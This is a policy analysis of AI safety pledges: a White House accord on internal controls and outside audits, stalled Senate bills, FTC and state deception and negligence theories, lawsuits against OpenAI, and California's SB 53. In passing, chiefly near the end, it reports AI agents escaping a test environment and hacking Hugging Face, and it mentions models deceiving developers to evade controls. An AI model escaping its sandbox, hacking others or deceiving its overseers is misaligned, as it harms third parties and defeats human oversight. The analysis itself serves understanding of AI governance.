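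Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Some accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all signed the White House commitments in 2023. Only five of the fifteen companies that signed that year signed the new accord, and xAI was the only new signatory.

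These absences matter because the text is about every company "training and deploying" frontier models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that few companies train such models but many deploy them. It is unclear whether any of the companies that deploy them will adopt the four layers.

### "Should" and "are committed"

The accord's last sentence commits the six companies that signed it to the controls and audits they recommend for all frontier companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as saying that, whether or not anyone requires these measures, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". AI Central objects that the document uses "should" throughout, and without the last sentence it would only be advice to the industry,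 which no signatory could break. Because the companies included that sentence, a signatory that never hired an auditor would be breaking its promise.

The promise is still vague, because the text doesn't define what makes a control "robust" or an auditor "independent". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. Trump also signed it, but all the measures are left to the companies, whereas in 2023 the Biden administration had at least undertaken to develop an executive order.

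Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". When a reporter asked why technology executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him giving a more practical reason, that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. His complexity argument is hard to reconcile with the accord's third layer, under which each company brings in an outsider to do roughly what he called "very hard".

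### What supporters and critics said

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. He told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, praised its "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review".

The National Law Review makes a more detailed case for the audits. Banks and public companies already use independent auditors because managers shouldn't be the only judges of whether their own controls work. This matters more in AI, where developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, and where a rulebook listing every technical safeguard could soon become outdated. The comparison is useful, but it also shows what the accord's audits lack. Public companies choose and pay their financial auditors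 too, but those auditors must apply standards required by law, and a regulator inspects their work.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the accord "a recipe for disaster". In December, after the Senate Banking Committee had questioned Huang about possible Chinese access to advanced chips, she said his actions showed why he "cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Her example concerned chip sales, not model safety, so it is weak evidence of whether Nvidia will keep this promise. But it shows how one signatory's misconduct can weaken the case for trusting all of them.

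Her Democratic colleague Brian Schatz objected more generally to self-regulation. In the Senate earlier on the day of the signing, he asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market flotations in history would restrain themselves if doing so hurt their share price. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation because the American public currently bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

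The newsletter AI Central makes a different criticism, arguing that the signatories already operate all four layers and that the accord commits them to less than any of them had publicly demanded that month. Amodei, for example, had called for a slowdown and for outside evaluators working inside the companies. AI Central also argues that if Congress later turned the four layers into law, the six signatories would have written their own rules, and smaller developers would have to pay for systems that the big ones already had.

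The claim that nothing in the accord is new is probably right for some companies. NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after the summer's incidents, so if either hires an auditor, that is weak evidence that the accord was the reason. But the accord also asks companies to "empower" the internal team, which might require a real change at a company that already has a safety team but lets managers overrule it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the company's worst incident, and that nobody had acted on them. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had given its safety team more authority.

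### Did the accord hold up a law?

A few hours before the White House released the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. That procedure fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The table compares his bill with the two voluntary arrangements.

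| | June order | September accord | Warner's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force on companies | None | None | Binding |
| Who examines the model or the controls | Federal government | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Access before release | 30 days | Not mentioned | At least 45 days |
| Who sets the standards | The government, in a confidential framework | The companies, meeting regularly | The board, with power to enforce them |
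| Reporting of incidents | Not part of the reported terms | To a committee of the company's board | To the government within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is at imminent risk |

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. His reasons, as Roll Call reports them, don't include the accord, though the timing looks suspicious because he presumably knew that the executives were meeting Trump that day. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China.

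Talks on an alternative, a bill on catastrophic risks that Cruz was working on with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had also stalled before anyone signed the accord. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published at 4:43 that morning, reported that both senators thought the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. Warner had doubts about the bill too. He told Reuters in mid-September (*'I'm not a doomer'*) that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened, when the point was to prevent them.

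Senators could also block AI bills without an accord. On 16 September, Rand Paul objected to a bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements on it. Cruz made a similar argument about haste on 29 September.

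Speaker Johnson's comments are better evidence of forestalling. When reporters asked him about legislation after the White House meeting, he did not commit to drafting any or describe what he would want in it, and pointed instead to the industry's "statement of principles". However, AP had reported two weeks earlier that Johnson was largely deferring to the White House, which already opposed regulation. He would probably have declined to commit even without the accord, but that would have been harder to defend.

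Johnson also said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report. Obsolescence is a reasonable worry about a statute full of technical detail, but a weaker objection to Warner's bill, which would have left technical standards to a board that could revise them.

The June order may have hurt the prospects for a law more than the accord did. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told Semafor that before the order "we were willing to talk". She didn't explain what had changed, and she also thought it was already late in the year for a bill. The companies hoped the order would help persuade Congress to act, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spent the next day on Capitol Hill promoting a plan that included mandatory review of models. These companies were using a voluntary arrangement to argue for a law, though they also wanted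 relief from differing state rules.

The accord was poorly timed to delay legislation. A pledge probably reassures people most when it is new, but Warner expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November, so there were few congressional votes to influence in those weeks. The Democrats then won both chambers, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about frontier models.

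The bills in Congress have become stronger since the signing. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals in early December: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, as it would require developers to get a licence before releasing such a model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that the voluntary review ordered in June has become hard to refuse.

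The FRONTIER Act shares several features with the accord, including outside evaluations and internal risk controls. But OpenAI was already backing the bill two weeks before the signing, so the bill's drafters can't have taken these ideas from the accord. The bill's treatment of the states has changed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the original version would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reports, while the revision proposed in November would keep state laws that are more protective. A separate bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to shut down, was still in committee in late November.

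None of these bills had become law by early December, and Trump can veto any that pass. The Democrats' new Senate majority is also four votes short of the sixty that most bills need. There is little sign that the accord delayed a federal law in 2026, mainly because these other obstacles were already delaying one. The accord could matter more in 2027 if the six companies meet their deadlines, because opponents of a bill could then cite that as evidence that self-policing works, which they could not do in September.

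### The task force and its dates

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission was already investigating some of the signatories. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should be due around the start of February 2027.

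The task force could ask for more than the accord does. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about hacking incidents, security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Kupor said in October that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said auditors might report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the revised FRONTIER Act, objected that the task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress. A later president could also abolish it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

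The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published these dates that evening. The first two columns follow Stan's summary.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must end |
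| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet and check that the company is complying | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

The dates make the accord much easier to check, but its wording is firmer on some promises than on others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, in which the companies "committed" to having the minimum standards in place but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company whose committee first met in March could still say that it had aimed for January.

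The order of the deadlines is also a problem. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the committee could hold its first meeting on time with no audit to read.

Each company also sets its own standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. A strict company and a lenient one could both pass, just as each Seoul signatory could by setting its own thresholds. But the signatories promised to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices, which might narrow the differences between companies. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already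 sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The published terms do not bar a company from choosing an auditor that depends on it for business. NPR describes a lopsided relationship between AI companies and their outside evaluators, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the audits but wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the company has not promised to publish their findings.

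Even an independent auditor would find the work difficult. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to infer much from test results about behaviour outside the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Checking whether an alarm goes off when it should is easier than predicting what an agent will do, so the accord's narrower audit may be more achievable than a general judgement of safety. But the auditor would still have to anticipate how an agent might get past the alarm.

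Neither set of deadlines had arrived by early December 2026, so no company had yet met or missed one. The roadmaps will be the easiest to verify, because the companies agreed to announce them. xAI will be a more informative case than Anthropic or OpenAI, because it finished its Seoul framework six months late and did not sign the 2023 commitments. If xAI names a credible auditor by 31 December, that would be some evidence that a president's request and a deadline can get a company to act when it has been slow to do so on its own.

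## Company promises as evidence before courts and regulators

If a company that signed the White House accord has no outside auditor on 1 January 2027, it will face no penalty under the accord. The pledge probably isn't a contract, because the government promised nothing in return. But American law punishes companies that mislead customers and makes careless companies pay for the harm they cause, and a broken promise can be evidence of deception or carelessness. This theory is untested for AI safety pledges made to governments. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly penalised anyone for breaking one.

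### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The test has three elements:

1. The company made a representation, left out information or engaged in some practice.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.
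3. It was material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices about a product.

The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or find a customer who believed the claim.

Most cases end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order, often lasting twenty years, to stop making the false claim. The Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but breaking the order can bring penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The Commission can sometimes recover customers' money too, though a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its quickest way to get refunds.

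Suppose a developer promises at the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and repeats the promise on the web page where it sells its model to businesses. By the following March it has not hired one, and the promise is still on the page.

The Commission could easily prove the first element because the promise is explicit. It would have more trouble if the company had only signed the government's text, since the company's lawyers could say that it was addressing the president and not its customers. The date matters for the second element. The promise might have been sincere in November, but a hospital manager who reads the page in March would reasonably, and wrongly, assume that an auditor is at work.

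Materiality is the hardest element. The Commission normally presumes that explicit claims matter to customers, but the company could try to rebut this. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays probably doesn't consider who audits its developer. The hospital might have asked before buying, and a sales email that mentioned the auditor would be better evidence of materiality than the White House ceremony.

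If the Commission won, it would probably order the company to stop misrepresenting its audits. It might also require regular outside assessments, as it has in privacy cases, so the company could end up with something like the auditor it had promised. But the company could have avoided most of this by correcting the page. Deception law makes a company tell the truth about its auditor and doesn't make it hire one. Small changes in the facts would therefore matter a lot:

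| What the company tells customers | What it does | Strength of a deception case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has an independent auditor | Has hired none | Strong, because the claim was false from the start |
| It will hire an auditor by 31 December | Hires none and leaves the promise online | Fairly strong from 1 January |
| It will hire an auditor by 31 December | Announces in early December that it has dropped the plan | Weak, unless it never meant to hire one |
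| It will aim to have a board committee meet by 31 January | The committee first meets in March | Weak, unless it made no effort |
| It supports independent auditing | Hires none | Very weak |

### The argument that the White House pledges were enforceable

Jessica Rich, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau, argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), four days after the first White House pledges, that the Commission could enforce them. She pointed out that senior people from seven companies had publicly agreed to the commitments at the White House, and that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had then described them on their own websites. Some of the promises, such as testing models for listed risks, applied immediately. Rich argued that the Commission could judge the promises by the overall impression they left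 on an ordinary customer. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Commission, made a similar point in 2026.

Rich's best precedent is Safe Harbor, a former programme under which American companies certified to the US Commerce Department that they followed privacy principles when handling Europeans' data. Joining was voluntary, but the Commission took action against many companies that falsely claimed to comply, including fourteen that settled in 2014. The comparison with AI pledges is imperfect because officials designed Safe Harbor for the Commission to enforce. Many of the accused companies had also kept advertising a certification that had lapsed, which is much easier to prove than inadequate red-teaming.

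Another of her examples shows how an order can lead to a fine. In 2011 Google accepted an order over broken privacy promises. The next year it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code.

Rich acknowledged that the White House text left "wiggle room" with words like "developing" and "prioritizing". She also noted that most of the Commission's privacy cases had ended in settlements, which means judges have seldom tested its reading of such promises. She expected the Commission to find ways to enforce the AI pledges, but it brought no case to enforce them in the remaining eighteen months of Biden's presidency.

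Under President Trump, the Commission has become less willing to restrict AI products but still pursues false advertising. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls this a "dual approach". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Commission to review its earlier investigations and orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the Commission cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews, because the possibility of misuse did not make the tool illegal. But it has also acted against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of its AI-text detector, and against companies that falsely claimed their advertising service listened to conversations through people's devices. The largest of these sellers agreed to pay $880,000.

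If a company falsely claimed to have an auditor, the case would resemble Workado's, so current policy doesn't rule out action against the company. But the recent cases that DiResta describes concern what a product could do or how much money it would earn. None involves a company's internal safety controls or a promise to a government.

### The Commission's inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, the Commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls the investigation the first major American regulatory action since reports emerged of AI agents going rogue. The Commission had opened the inquiry during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential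 AI risks* (2026), so the inquiry wasn't a response to the accord.

In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that they sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC also wanted some of the companies' marketing materials and planned to question their top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, because those materials show what the companies told customers. Neither article mentions a pledge to a government, though the FTC could still ask about one.

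The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House task force, so he would probably learn quickly that a company had missed a deadline. But penalising the company would draw attention to the failure of a policy he helps run.

### Florida's lawsuit

State attorneys general can bring very similar cases, and Florida's has gone further than the Commission. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts under Florida law, including deception, negligence and public nuisance. Florida's test for deception is close to the federal one, but the state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without first obtaining an order. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that a New Mexico jury found 75,000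 violations by Meta, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million. At Florida's maximum, the same number of violations would come to $750 million.

In their complaint, Florida's lawyers rely on what OpenAI told the public and never mention the White House or Seoul commitments. They cite, for example, a social media post that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", a statement that safety is "core to our mission", and advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm. They contrast these claims with suicides, bad medical advice and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman who had consulted ChatGPT killed two people.

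The plaintiffs come close to using a safety pledge in two places. One is OpenAI's public promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to keep advanced AI from turning against people. The complaint alleges that the team got 1–2%, mostly on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The promise was specific and is probably the nearest thing in the case to a broken safety commitment, but OpenAI did not make it to a government.

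Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model to one week to launch before Google, although its own safety framework required extensive testing of high-risk systems. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about ten months after promising the White House to test major models for dangers. Quoting that promise would have added little to the state's case, because it covered only models more powerful than those already available, and OpenAI could have disputed whether GPT-4o qualified. The promise would also have done little to support Florida's claim that OpenAI misled consumers, since far more of them will have seen an advertisement than a White House document.

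On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing any model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. Sutton's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state cited a speech by Altman to the United Nations Security Council and incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked outside servers.

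Uthmeier used Altman's calls for a slowdown against him. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, he called the motion "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". This exaggerates what Altman had endorsed, because wanting every developer to slow down doesn't mean agreeing that OpenAI should stop alone. His warnings are more useful to Florida as evidence that OpenAI knew about the dangers. Uthmeier filed the motion a day before OpenAI signed the accord, so he couldn't cite the company's new promise to hire an auditor, but he could in a later filing.

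### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on a federal law about children's online privacy. A federal judge then returned it to state court, Dickerson reported in September (*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Altman has also reserved the argument that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him personally.

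OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the university shooting. Its filings in private lawsuits over the same attack suggest how it might defend itself against the state. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in other suits the company argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, which would defeat claims that the product was defective.

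In reply to the injunction request, OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also asked for industry-wide rules. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in mid-November that the injunction request was still pending.

### Other lawsuits built on public statements

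Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. The Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports claims that the company harmed children and deceived adults. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. Neither article mentions a pledge to a government, although one of the eight complaints may cite such a pledge.

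In November a group of nonprofits sued five of the accord's six signatories, all except Nvidia, to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the plaintiffs cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. They also argue that no industry has the right to regulate itself when its products are this dangerous. On that view the accord is part of the problem, so they would have little reason to ask a court to enforce it.

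It makes sense to cite an interview in which an executive predicts catastrophe rather than a hedged pledge. The interview is vivid and easy to understand, whereas a company can defend the pledge line by line.

### Pledges and reasonable care

A person injured by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence even if it never misled anyone. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. A pledge would mostly help her prove the failure to take reasonable care, because it shows that the company knew of a risk and considered a particular precaution practical.

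One common test for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose an outside audit costs $5 million and would halve a 2% chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected saving is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so skipping the audit looks careless. Real cases rarely have such exact figures, but a company that had promised to hire an auditor would struggle to argue that audits were useless or too expensive.

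The pledge would not settle whether a company was negligent. American courts usually let a jury hear about a company's own safety rules but don't treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because that would penalise companies for setting stricter rules than the law requires. Keeping a pledge isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same reasoning, an injured person could argue that the precautions in the White House accord are inadequate.

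Pledges could also affect companies that never signed them, in the way Wildeford described. If all six signatories hire auditors, a developer that has no auditor becomes easier to sue.

A promise can sometimes create a duty as well as help define one. Many American courts hold that a company that promises to protect others may be liable if someone relied on that promise. A hospital might, for instance, drop its own tests of a diagnostic model because the developer had promised an outside audit. If no audit took place and the model harmed a patient, the patient could point to the hospital's reliance. A stranger harmed by an AI agent's hacking would find it much harder to show that anyone had relied on the developer's promise. Florida's lawyers allege that OpenAI's duties "were assumed voluntarily", referring to its decision to sell ChatGPT in the state rather than to a safety promise.

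Causation may be the biggest difficulty. The patient would have to show that an auditor would probably have found the fault and that the company would have fixed it in time. Since the accord lets each company set its own standards, the auditor might have approved the system that hurt her.

### When a government's statement binds it

Governments can also bind themselves through public promises, a rule the International Court of Justice applied in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the proceedings and continued testing despite the court's interim order. But in 1974 its president and its defence and foreign ministers announced several times that France would move its tests underground after that summer's series.

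The court held in December 1974 that these statements legally bound France, even though nobody had signed an agreement and neither Australia nor New Zealand had given anything in return. The judges reasoned that good faith requires a state to keep a public promise if it intended to be bound by it. They then voted nine to six to end the case without deciding whether the tests had been legal, because France had already committed itself to stopping them.

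This surprised many lawyers because the French statements sounded more like an announcement of plans than a legal undertaking. The court was more cautious in 1986, when it considered an interview in which Mali's president had said that his government would accept an African commission's decision on its border with Burkina Faso. The judges found that he had not bound Mali, partly because the two countries could have made a formal agreement instead.

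Governments at an AI summit could negotiate a treaty instead, so choosing a declaration is evidence that they don't intend to be bound. Their drafters reinforce this with soft verbs and sometimes an explicit disclaimer, as in the American declaration on military AI. A leader speaking without a script is more likely to create an obligation by accident. If a prime minister had announced at Bletchley Park that Britain would never use a certain kind of autonomous weapon after 2025, that promise would have been much closer to the French statements.

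Another state would still need a court with power to hear the case. France withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in 1974, the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s, and China doesn't accept it. A binding promise may also cover less than other states hoped. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but continued underground until 1996. When New Zealand returned to the court in 1995, the judges refused to reopen the earlier case because that case had concerned only atmospheric tests.

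## When voluntary commitments become law: California and the European Union

After France made its promise, a court ruled that it was binding. California and the European Union have instead attached duties to AI companies' promises in advance. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it or face a penalty. The EU sets out the duties in a statute, and companies can sign a voluntary code that explains how to meet them.

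### What California took from the frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

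These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects. Most also appear in the Seoul commitments, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. One addition is the risk from models that a company uses only internally.

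California requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. It does not require the company to promise, as companies did in Seoul, to stop when a model is too risky. But if a company writes that promise into its framework, the duty to comply with the framework makes the promise enforceable.

The law also closes two gaps that helped Google defend its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company must publish its safety report by the time it deploys a model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so Google would struggle to describe its release to free users as an evaluation.

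A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group. It also applies to materially false statements about following the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban on false statements doesn't mention customers or purchases, so it should be easier to enforce than federal deception law.

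Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Before 2026, a company that skipped the test only broke its word. Now it could owe $1 million under California's SB 53. The company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could apparently drop the laboratory on the day of a launch and explain why four weeks later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) points out that the law doesn't prescribe any particular safety standards, so the company could also have promised less from the start.

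Making frameworks binding therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones. In February 2026, the month after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, although the reasons it gave were about competitors, not the law.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The checking is the weaker part, because no official has to inspect anything. The state does receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

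### The first alleged breach

The first public allegation of a violation of SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group outside the government, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The allegation could lead to fines under SB 53, whereas it would have been an argument about wording under the Seoul commitments.

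OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods, and said that indirect tests and its own experts had found no such ability in this model. It also said it had used the safety report published with the model to clarify the framework's ambiguous wording.

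The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't prove that the new one lacked this ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

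The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty since. That leaves open how a court would interpret an unclear framework. Companies would benefit from writing unclear frameworks if a court accepted the meaning they say they intended, but they would have a reason to be precise if it read the text as an ordinary reader would or held ambiguities against them.

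### An attack that the law didn't cover

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

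OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, although SB 53 didn't require it to. The state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most kinds of "critical safety incident" under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

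The Assembly committee's analysis helps to explain this gap. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

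OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Such monitoring would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

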